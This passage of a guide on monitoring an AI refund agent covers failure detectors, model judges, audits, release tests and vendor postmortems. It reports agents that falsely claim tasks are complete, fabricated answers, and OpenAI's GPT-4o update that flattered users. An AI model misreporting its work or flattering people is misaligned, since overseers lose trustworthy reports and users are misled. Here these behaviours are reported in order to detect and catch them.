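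About 62% of the stock-market traces were abnormal, far more than a working agent should produce. The detector trained on normal traces wrongly flagged about 3% of such traces. If only 0.5% of runs failed, about one flag in eight would mark a real failure, even if the detector caught omissions as well as it caught loops.

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025), also from IBM, tested methods for finding wasteful loops in 1,575 traces, 57 of which had one. The best method found 86% of the loops, but 38% of its alarms were false. Its 98% accuracy is not very informative, since always answering "no loop" would have been 96% accurate.

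*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested detectors on the failures of an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. Most of these failures were omissions. Replaying 596 failed runs showed that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent had typically stopped or handed the customer over before finishing the task.

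The table shows each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A model judge's opinion | 0.43 |
| Text unlike that of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Unusual sequences of steps | 0.62 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Repeated steps | 0.67 |
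| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| The model's internal states | 0.79 |

Counting steps worked better than looking for loops, because an agent can give up without repeating anything. The judge was useless because it classified 99% of runs as failures. The best detector compared the numbers inside the model at each step with those from successful runs. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't make this comparison. Even this detector's score fell to 0.62 on the 73 failures that involved no tool error.

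With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of the best detector's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, 6% if 1% failed, and about 3% if 0.5% failed. With 3% of alarms correct, reviewers would have to read about 50 of the refund agent's traces a day to find one or two failures, which would roughly break even at $2.50 per review and $80 per error. The agent in the study was a small model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so the results could be better or worse for a much more capable agent.

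Naagarajan and Streif cite broader evidence on weak judges from Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). Advani studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the database shows it hasn't. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check whether the fault was gone. This suggests that independent checking discourages false claims, though the telephone tasks also differed in other ways.

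Five model judges with five different prompts all scored below 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. Giving them the full task description, including requirements the agent wasn't given, didn't help. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Its score fell to about 0.69 or lower when Advani trained it on airline customers and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50–100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting brought the score back up to about 0.8.

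Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance because, judging by the published precision figures, false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false successes in its sample by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC scores are a better basis for preferring the classifier because they don't depend on how common failures are.

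### How much a random audit can show

A random audit can find failures that don't look unusual. Suppose that, besides its known errors, the refund agent wrongly refunds the delivery charge in 0.5% of cases. Customers don't complain, and the comparison of refunds with returned goods doesn't include amounts, so nobody finds out.

If staff audit 200 random cases, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one with this error, since the chance of finding none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If they find none, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate an audit of 200 would find no errors about 5% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases audited. For the retailer, 1.5% would be seven or eight wrong refunds a day.

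If the error rate is 0.5%, staff would need to read about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which would take 50 hours at five minutes per case. Small audits are even worse at detecting a change in the rate. If it doubled to 1%, an audit of 200 cases would find three or more errors only 32% of the time, and it would find that many 8% of the time even if the rate stayed at 0.5%.

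These calculations assume that the auditors recognise every error they read. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they agreed on eight. If the retailer's auditors recognise 70% of errors, their chance of finding at least one error in 200 cases falls from 63% to 50%. A trace that contains a false warehouse record looks correct, so the auditors should also check the payment, the returned item and the price that the customer originally paid in each case.

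The retailer can save reading time if it suspects where the errors are. Suppose the wrong delivery refunds happen only when a customer returns part of an order, which accounts for 10% of requests. The error rate in that group is then 5%, and auditing 60 such cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. To estimate the overall rate, the retailer has to multiply the group's error rate by 10%. It should still audit some cases at random, because this approach works only for errors that somebody already suspects.

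### Correcting a judge's count

A model judge can read every case, but its count includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it misses. The retailer can correct the count if it knows two things about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right decisions that it leaves unflagged. The correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, is:

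true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 4.5% of cases. The true error rate is then 0.015 ÷ 0.67, or about 2.2%. The table applies these rates to a week of 3,500 refund decisions.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 55 | 103 | 158 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 3,319 | 3,342 |
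| All | 78 | 3,422 | 3,500 |

Only about a third of the flags are right. Reading all 158 would take about 13 hours but still be worthwhile, because a review is worth the time if the chance of an error is above about 3%.

The corrected rate is much less certain than it looks. The same flag rate would imply an error rate of 0.8% if the judge's specificity were 96%, and 3.7% if it were 98%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, using a set of cases that both people and the judge have graded. If that set had 100 wrong and 300 right decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the retailer's error rate would be zero to about 5%.

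Lee and colleagues advise collecting more of whichever type of case contributes most to the uncertainty. When errors are rare, those are the correct decisions, because a small misjudgement of the false-alarm rate affects almost every case. With 3,000 correct decisions, the estimated range for the error rate would narrow to roughly 1–4%. But if staff read 3,000 random cases and counted the errors, they would know the rate to within about half a percentage point. For rare failures, the correction therefore saves work only if the retailer can reuse the labelled set many times.

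Reusing the correction is risky when the judge's accuracy depends on whose work it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.67 in the retailer's case. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading another's. Using a single correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which one was more accurate.

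Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. With the retailer's figures, a flag rate of zero would give an error rate of about −4.5%, which is impossible. A judge with 97% specificity should raise about 105 false alarms in 3,500 cases, so a week without flags would mean the judge had stopped working or nobody was receiving its results.

### Checking what actually happened

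The most direct way to find these failures is to compare what the agent says it did with a record that the agent doesn't control. Every night, the retailer's software can check that each "your refund is on its way" message has a matching payment in the bank's records, which catches refunds that were never sent. It can also match each payment with a returned item and an approved amount to catch payments that shouldn't have been made.

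Software can detect some false results by sending the same tool a second query. Dip and colleagues check a filtered count by also requesting the count for the opposite filter. For example, the number of orders with a return plus the number without one must equal the total number of orders. If the warehouse system doesn't apply the filter, both queries count every order, and the sum is twice the total.

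Their tests also show that a judge's performance depends more on the evidence it sees than on its intelligence. When software blocked every answer that a judge rejected, 71% of answers under silent faults were still wrong if the judge saw only the trace, and 6% if it also saw the extra queries. With no protection, seven models gave wrong answers in 74% of faulty runs, and warning the agent based on the extra queries reduced this only to 70%. When the software withheld the doubtful number instead, the figure fell to 1.7%. The agents then mostly said that they couldn't determine the answer, so the retailer would need staff to take over those requests.

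The protection was weaker on nine real databases, where the agents were given instructions with one filter misnamed and wrong answers fell from 90% to 21%. The checks also can't detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent, such as a false warehouse record.

A check against the agent's own data is less independent. Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to supervise the agent and a program to compare its answers with the tools' outputs. Together, these cut fabricated answers from 17% to 11%. But an agent that correctly adds up only half the rows of a file would probably pass this comparison, because the program would add up the same half.

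### Alerts for events that should have happened

Most alerts respond to an event, so they don't go off when an expected event fails to happen. To catch these omissions, the retailer needs a list of expected events with deadlines, and software that raises an alert if a deadline passes without the event. For example, the nightly comparison should finish by six in the morning and record how many refunds it checked. Every claim passed to a person should have a decision within two days, and every customer should receive an answer.

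Wu applies this idea to monitors by having each one regularly update a small file, and a separate program checks how old the file is. Another program compares the list of jobs that should run with the jobs the computer has scheduled. Wu added this second check after writing, testing and registering a new daily analysis but never adding it to the schedule.

The alert also needs a route that doesn't depend on the system being monitored. When the assistant's message gateway failed for nine hours, three separate alarms also failed. A filter had silenced alerts for the night, another program wrote a warning to a log without sending an alert, and a restart script reported success without checking. If the refund agent's alerts go out through the same messaging service as its replies to customers, the retailer won't be alerted if that service fails.

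### Testing the monitors

Planted failures test a monitor just as planted defects test the people who review procedures. The retailer can add a fake refund with no returned item to a copy of the data, run the nightly comparison on it, and see whether the alert reaches the right person. It should count the test as passed only when that person acknowledges the alert. The coffee brand's judge would have passed a test that checked only its notes, even though the notes had no effect on the gate.

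The interval between tests limits how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. With a weekly test, the retailer would have relied on a broken comparison for three or four days on average before finding out, rather than about half a day with a daily one. The retailer should plant each type of failure that the monitor is supposed to catch, because a comparison may still find missing returns after it has stopped checking amounts. The share of planted failures that raise an alert is a useful leading indicator because it shows whether the retailer can trust the monitor when it reports no failures.

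A planted failure can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Wu injected 16 faults into the live code repository, 10 based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, though not on the first attempt, and this result doesn't show whether they would catch other faults.

### Reading the output on a schedule

To find problems nobody has imagined, Wu relies on a weekly half hour in which the operator reads what the user received and isn't allowed to write code. This suits an assistant that sends a few long messages a day, most of which the owner can read. It would work less well for the retailer, because half an hour is only enough to read six full traces, which would have an 11% chance of including one of the refund agent's ordinary errors.

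The retailer would do better to spend the time skimming about 180 customer messages, at ten seconds each. A reader is unlikely to spot one wrong amount that way, but could notice that every message since Thursday has the same refund date, or that nobody in the sample had a claim passed to a person. Faults like these affect many cases at once, so a small sample is enough to reveal them. The reader should look at the messages as customers received them, because the retailer's own copy may still contain the text even if another component deleted it before delivery.

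## Keeping indicators usable when the agent changes often

An organisation can learn what is normal for an agent only if the agent stays the same for a while, and many agents don't. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described rapid change as a large barrier to monitoring. Vendors release features so often that companies struggle to check whether they can monitor each one before it goes live. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

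Suppose the invented retailer updates its refund agent every week, but wrong refunds take three weeks to discover. Its indicators still have to show whether each version is worse than the last.

### Eight things that can change

| What changes | Example | Possible effect on an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces it | Errors rise on rules that the old model happened to guess correctly |
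| Prompt | Developers ask for shorter replies | The agent gives fewer reasons, so the model judge flags more cases |
| Procedure | Staff rewrite the 30-day rule | Errors on borderline returns fall |
| Policy | The approval limit falls from 200 to 150 dollars | Skipped approvals rise because more requests need approval |
| Tools | The order lookup changes its date format | Wrong refusals rise |
| Knowledge | Staff add a returns page for a new product | The agent passes fewer requests to a person |
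| User traffic | Christmas gifts come back in January | Errors rise because gift returns are harder |
| Model judge | The judge's provider updates it | The share of flagged cases jumps |

Some of these changes affect an indicator without making the agent better or worse. If the lower limit means that 35 requests a day need approval instead of 25, an agent that still skips 1% of required approvals will skip about 130 a year instead of about 90.

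Each trace should therefore record the version of every component in use when the agent decided the case. A single release number isn't enough, because staff can edit a document or a provider can update a judge between releases. The trace should also record the date, product category and country to describe the traffic. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting the parts it affects.

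One indicator in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* is the share of tool calls with a recorded policy decision and policy version. The framework's highest maturity level requires logs for at least 95% of tool calls. That threshold may suit a hospital with agents from many suppliers. But the retailer's own software can label every call, so the retailer should treat any missing label as a fault.

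A company that rents its model from a vendor may not hear about every change to it. The retailer can check for unannounced changes by running the same 50 test cases every day and investigating when the results shift but its own version labels haven't changed.

### Errors that surface three versions later

With weekly updates and a 21-day detection delay, the retailer will have released about three newer versions by the time it learns of a version's errors. Suppose version A goes live in week 1. Its errors surface mainly in week 4, when version D is in use. If the retailer charts errors by the date it discovers them, D will appear to have caused them. Staff might then go back to version C, which probably has the same fault because each update usually keeps earlier changes.

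If A raised the error rate from 2% to 3%, it would add 35 errors a week. By the time a full week of A's errors had surfaced, the fault would have been active for four weeks and caused about 140 extra errors, costing about $11,200 at $80 each.

When old errors surface, staff should rerun those cases on the current version. If the cases still fail, the fault is still active. If they succeed, a later update has probably fixed the fault, and the retailer only has to correct the errors for the affected customers.

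Late results come too late to help decide whether next week's version should go live, but they can show whether the faster indicators were right. After 20 releases, the retailer can compare 20 versions' test results with their eventual error rates. These pairs are informative only if some versions differed a lot. With 300 test cases, chance alone moves the measured error rate by about 0.8 percentage points either way, which would hide most small differences.

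### How many cases a comparison needs

To compare two versions in use, the retailer needs roughly this many cases from each:

cases per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a rise from 2% to 3%, p is 2.5% and d is one percentage point, so each version needs about 3,900 cases. At 500 cases a day that takes eight days, so a weekly update would replace the version before the test had enough cases.

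| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases per version | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,100 | 28 |
| 3% | 3,900 | 8 |
| 4% | 1,160 | 2.3 |
| 6% | 380 | less than 1 |

The weekly tolerance of 2.7% requires less data, about 1,750 cases, because the retailer compares one week's errors with a normal rate that it treats as known. But when the agent changes every week, that rate is an average over many versions, and it is reliable only if they performed alike.

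Small comparisons also exaggerate the differences they detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this finding to work by Card and colleagues on language benchmarks. If the retailer compared a single day of each version, a difference would have to reach about 1.9 percentage points to count as significant. A true rise of one point would therefore look about twice as large whenever the test detected it.

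The retailer has four ways to cope:

- **Look only for large effects.** A week of use can reveal a doubling of errors, and the retailer can accept that it will learn about smaller changes later.
- **Count a more frequent event.** The warning about skipped steps marked about 7% of requests. If a fault raised that share by half, to 10.5%, two days of cases would show it, with no wait for errors to surface. A new model might skip steps without making more mistakes, however, so the retailer would have to check again that the warning predicts errors.
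- **Release less often.** A monthly release provides about 15,000 cases per version, enough to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%. But repairs have to wait, and a release that combines four weeks of changes makes it harder to find the one at fault.
- **Run both versions on the same cases.** This needs far fewer cases and can happen before any customer meets the new version.

The last option should come first in any release, and urgent repairs can go out separately from routine changes. A full release has seven steps:

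1. Assess the risks and authorise the change.
2. Rerun fixed test cases on the old and new versions.
3. Review the procedures that the change affects.
4. Give the new version a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest.
5. Stop the trial if errors exceed a limit set in advance.
6. Return to the old version if necessary, and check that the return worked.
7. Decide whether the indicators need new baselines.

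### Authorising the change

HSE gives equipment changes their own indicators. For its chemical storage site, it chose two leading indicators and one lagging indicator. The first leading indicator is the share of actions from hazard and operability studies (structured reviews of how a process could go wrong) that have been completed. It shows whether staff dealt with the risks they had identified. The second is the share of changes authorised in advance, which shows where pressure to act quickly may be creating danger. The lagging indicator is the number of times equipment falls below standard because of a badly managed change.

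In a risk assessment for the refund agent, the retailer might find that a new model could misread gift returns, and require developers to add 20 gift cases to the test. The retailer can track the share of these required actions finished before release, the share of updates authorised before release, and the number of updates it later had to reverse.

HSE left out two further indicators, whether staff documented each change and whether they checked the equipment afterwards. It called both important and easy to measure, and dropped them only to keep the list short. An agent's operator should probably keep both, since it can't compare versions without the documentation. The retailer can avoid a longer list by having its release software reject any update that lacks a version label, an approval or a test result. Managers then need to see only how often someone bypassed the software.

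The healthcare framework measures unapproved changes with a "control drift rate", the share of agents operating outside the approved policy, model, prompt or configuration. A rate above 30% puts an organisation at the lowest maturity level, and the higher levels allow at most 15%, 8% and 3%. The framework labels these limits an assumption, so they have a weaker basis than its limits for agents with named owners, which come from expert judgement.

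The evidence that the drift rate gives early warning is also weak. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* simulated three invented hospital organisations and compared each month's drift rate with the next month's incidents. The correlation was 0.59 in the medium-sized organisation, about 0.4 in the small one and about −0.5 in the large one, where incidents levelled off while drift kept rising. The simulation used assumed probabilities for drift and other events, so it can't show whether drift predicts incidents in a real hospital.

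A drift rate is useful to the supplier that runs the agent for 1,000 retailers, where a rate of 3% would mean that 30 agents have unapproved changes. A retailer with one agent can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, so it would do better to count the decisions its agent makes under an unapproved combination of versions, with a tolerance of zero.

### Rerunning fixed cases

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a frozen set of test cases that covers the main tasks and past failures. Software reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The new outputs are compared with the old ones to find broken requirements, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and the wording doesn't have to match.

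Because both versions answer the same cases, the retailer can compare them case by case. Suppose it runs 300 fixed cases, and the old version gets six wrong and the new one 14:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 284 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 2 | 4 |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends McNemar's test for results of this kind. The test ignores the 288 cases on which the versions agree. If chance alone decided which version did better on the other 12, they would split at least as unevenly as ten to two about 4% of the time. If the retailer treated the results as two separate samples of 300, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the retailer might dismiss the decline.

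The ten regressions deserve attention even if the new version has many gains. *The Regression Tax* (2026) used the same test to compare agents with and without libraries of written skills on 486 office tasks. It reports gains and regressions separately because a library that fixes many tasks can break nearly as many others. For the retailer, 12 gains on 20-dollar refunds wouldn't make up for ten regressions on 190-dollar ones.

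A single regression means little, because an agent can give different answers to the same case. If the refund agent's errors were random, two runs of the same version would disagree on about 12 of 300 cases. *The Regression Tax* ran each task only once per condition, so it couldn't measure this variation. The retailer can measure it by running the old version twice. More runs per case also make it possible to detect smaller differences between versions. In an example by Miller, cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the smallest detectable difference fell from 13.2% to 7.5%.

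*CASPER* (2026) takes up an argument by Ma and colleagues that single cases are too fine a unit for detecting regressions and the overall average is too coarse. They favour groups of related cases on which a model should perform alike. The retailer could group its cases by refund rule. If seven of the ten regressions involve final-sale items, staff can start by checking how the agent applies the final-sale rule.

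A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows three verdicts. A version fails if it is significantly worse by at least a minimum amount chosen in advance. It passes if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a decline of that size. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the retailer used separate samples of 300 cases, it would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, so finding no significant difference would be inconclusive.

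Under this definition, a very large test that shows a decline is real but trivial also counts as inconclusive, even though the retailer could reasonably release that version.

Fixed cases become less useful as developers adapt the agent to them. The retailer should keep its weekly test of new cases to estimate the error rate, and use the fixed ones only to compare versions. When a policy changes, staff also have to update the expected answers.

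Staff should also put the six review questions to the affected procedures before any customer meets the new version.

### A trial beside the old version

The retailer then gives the new version one request in seven for a week, or about 500 cases. It assigns customers at random and keeps each customer on the same version, so nobody gets two different answers. Since both versions work in the same week, a rush of gift returns affects them equally. The trial also limits the damage from a bad update. The one described earlier, which raised errors from ten a day to 33, would cause about three extra errors a day instead of 23.

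Waiting 21 days for the results would take too long, so staff spend about six hours a day reading all 71 or so traces and comparing them with the warehouse and bank records. They should also check a sample of the old version's cases in the same way, without knowing which version handled each case. Staff miss some errors, so the limit has to be based on how many they normally find in the old version's cases.

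Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the retailer ran a significance test every day for a week and stopped the trial at the first p-value below 5%, it would stop about 17% of trials in which the new version was no worse. To keep the overall risk at 5%, it would have to use a threshold of about 1.3% for each of the seven tests.

A simpler rule is to stop as soon as the new version makes its 16th error. The running total can only rise, so staff can check it as often as they like without causing more false alarms. Assuming they find every error, the rule works as follows:

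| True error rate | Chance of stopping within 500 cases |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 43% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 6.6% | over 99% |

If the rate were 6.6%, as it was with the bad update, the trial would usually stop on the fourth day. A rise to 3% would more often than not fail to stop the trial, so the retailer has to keep monitoring after the full release. Some failures, such as sending money to another customer's card, should stop the trial at once.

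### Returning to the old version

An update is harder to reverse if it combines several changes. Suppose the retailer shortened its return window on 1 April and released a new prompt the same day. If it reverses the whole update, the agent will apply the old return window again. Developers need to be able to restore the old prompt while leaving the new policy in place.

Someone also has to confirm that the old version stays in place. OpenAI described an outage in which a faulty configuration disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers. Engineers restored the earlier configuration, but a bug in the deployment system left the faulty one unblocked, and an automated process applied it again, causing a second disruption. The retailer can guard against this by checking the version labels on new traces for several days. The labels also identify every decision the faulty version made,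 so staff can review and correct those cases.

### When to reset a baseline

A baseline is the normal value that the retailer compares new results with. It needs resetting when a change, such as a lower approval limit, alters what an indicator measures, or when the agent has lastingly improved. If an update cut errors from 2% to 1%, the error rate could then more than double without exceeding the old tolerance of 2.7%. A tolerance of about 1.5% would be as strict as the old one.

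An automatic reset after every release would be dangerous. Suppose each weekly update adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. The retailer would need about 320,000 cases per version to detect that increase, yet after 20 weeks the error rate would have doubled from 2% to 4%. The retailer should therefore keep an old version as a fixed reference and compare the current version with it every few months, running both on the same test cases under today's policies.

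OpenAI's models developed a harmless habit in this gradual way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that, starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. No drop in a test score or jump in a training measure pointed to a particular change. According to The Deep Feed (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025. But Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI first linked the habit to its cause only after releasing GPT-5.4.

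Splitting the data by configuration pointed clearly to the cause. Two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used a personality setting called "Nerdy", a rate nearly 80 times that of other traffic. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward that happened to favour creature metaphors, and the habit spread to other training data.

The management team should approve each reset, since a new baseline can hide a breach. The record should include the old value, the new value and the reason, and the chart should show a break at the reset.

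### Changing the judge

Switching to a new model judge can make an indicator's earlier and later values incomparable, even if the new judge is better. Suppose the old judge catches 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 3% of right ones, while the new judge catches 80% and wrongly flags 4%. With a true error rate of 2.2%, the share of flagged cases rises from 4.5% to 5.7% on the day of the switch, although the agent hasn't changed. The correction for judge errors gives 2.2% in both cases, but only if the retailer has measured both judges' error rates.

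The retailer can keep the series usable in four steps:

1. Leave the agent unchanged during the week of the switch.
2. Have both judges grade that week's traces, and have people grade a sample that includes both flagged and unflagged cases.
3. Have the new judge regrade stored traces from the previous two or three months.
4. Show both series on the chart for the period in which they overlap.

Regrading old traces is safer than multiplying the old figures by a fixed ratio, because a judge's accuracy can depend on which model it grades. Regrading requires the retailer to have kept the traces and the policies in force at the time.

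A provider may also update a judge without notice. To detect this, the retailer can have the judge regrade the same 200 stored traces every week. The traces never change, so any shift in the grades beyond the judge's usual variation must come from a change in the judge.

### Regressions that developers missed

AI developers with far more data than the retailer have released faulty updates after their own tests looked good. The table lists seven faults that OpenAI and Anthropic have described.

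| Fault | What looked good | What pointed to the problem | From release to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering model, April 2025 | Stored tests and a trial with users | Some expert testers, then early use | 3 days |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Benchmarks, spot checks and a small first release | User reports | 30 days |
| Anthropic: corrupted text, August 2025 | The same | User reports | 8 days |
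| Anthropic: faulty choice of words, August 2025 | The same | User reports | About 10 days |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default, March 2026 | Tests showed only a slight decline | User reports | 34 days |
| Anthropic: lost reasoning, March 2026 | Code reviews, automatic tests and staff use | User reports | 15 days |
| Anthropic: limit on reply length, April 2026 | Several weeks of internal tests | User reports, then a broader test | 4 days |

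OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the test results were good and users in the trial seemed to like the model. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

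OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The trial with users couldn't make up for this, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. A model trained to please its raters will tend to get good ratings. OpenAI also thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial. A company should therefore test the exact combination it plans to release.

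Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. The earliest began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from normal variation, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. Its tests missed the decline in quality partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made it hard to connect the reports to any one change.

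Version records would help the retailer with a fault like that. If 0.8% of its requests went to a faulty server and the agent got half of those wrong, the overall error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.4%. Detecting that rise would take nearly seven weeks of cases from before the fault and as many from after it. If each trace recorded which server handled the request, the retailer would see 14 errors in 28 requests to the faulty server in one week, when fewer than one error would be normal.

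Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that affected its coding agent in March and April 2026. These changes also overlapped, and their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

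The agent lost its reasoning because of a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug instead cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repeated itself. Staff had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because an unrelated change to how the software displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers.

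The choice of test cases can determine whether a decline is detected. Several weeks of testing found no decline from the limit on reply length, but when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt, and it plans trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable.

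The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of mistake, because the indicator worked but Anthropic tolerated a larger decline than its users were willing to accept. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster replies, and it judged the trade worthwhile.

These accounts can't show how often release tests succeed, because developers rarely publish reports about faults they caught in time. The accounts also make user reports look more reliable than they are, since nobody writes a postmortem about unfounded complaints.

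The retailer should still count complaints by version. But overpaid customers, like the users who liked the flattering model, have little reason to complain, so the retailer has to rely on its auditors to find overpayments. If an experienced auditor says that a new version seems too generous, the retailer should extend the trial and read more of that version's approvals, even if every indicator is within tolerance.
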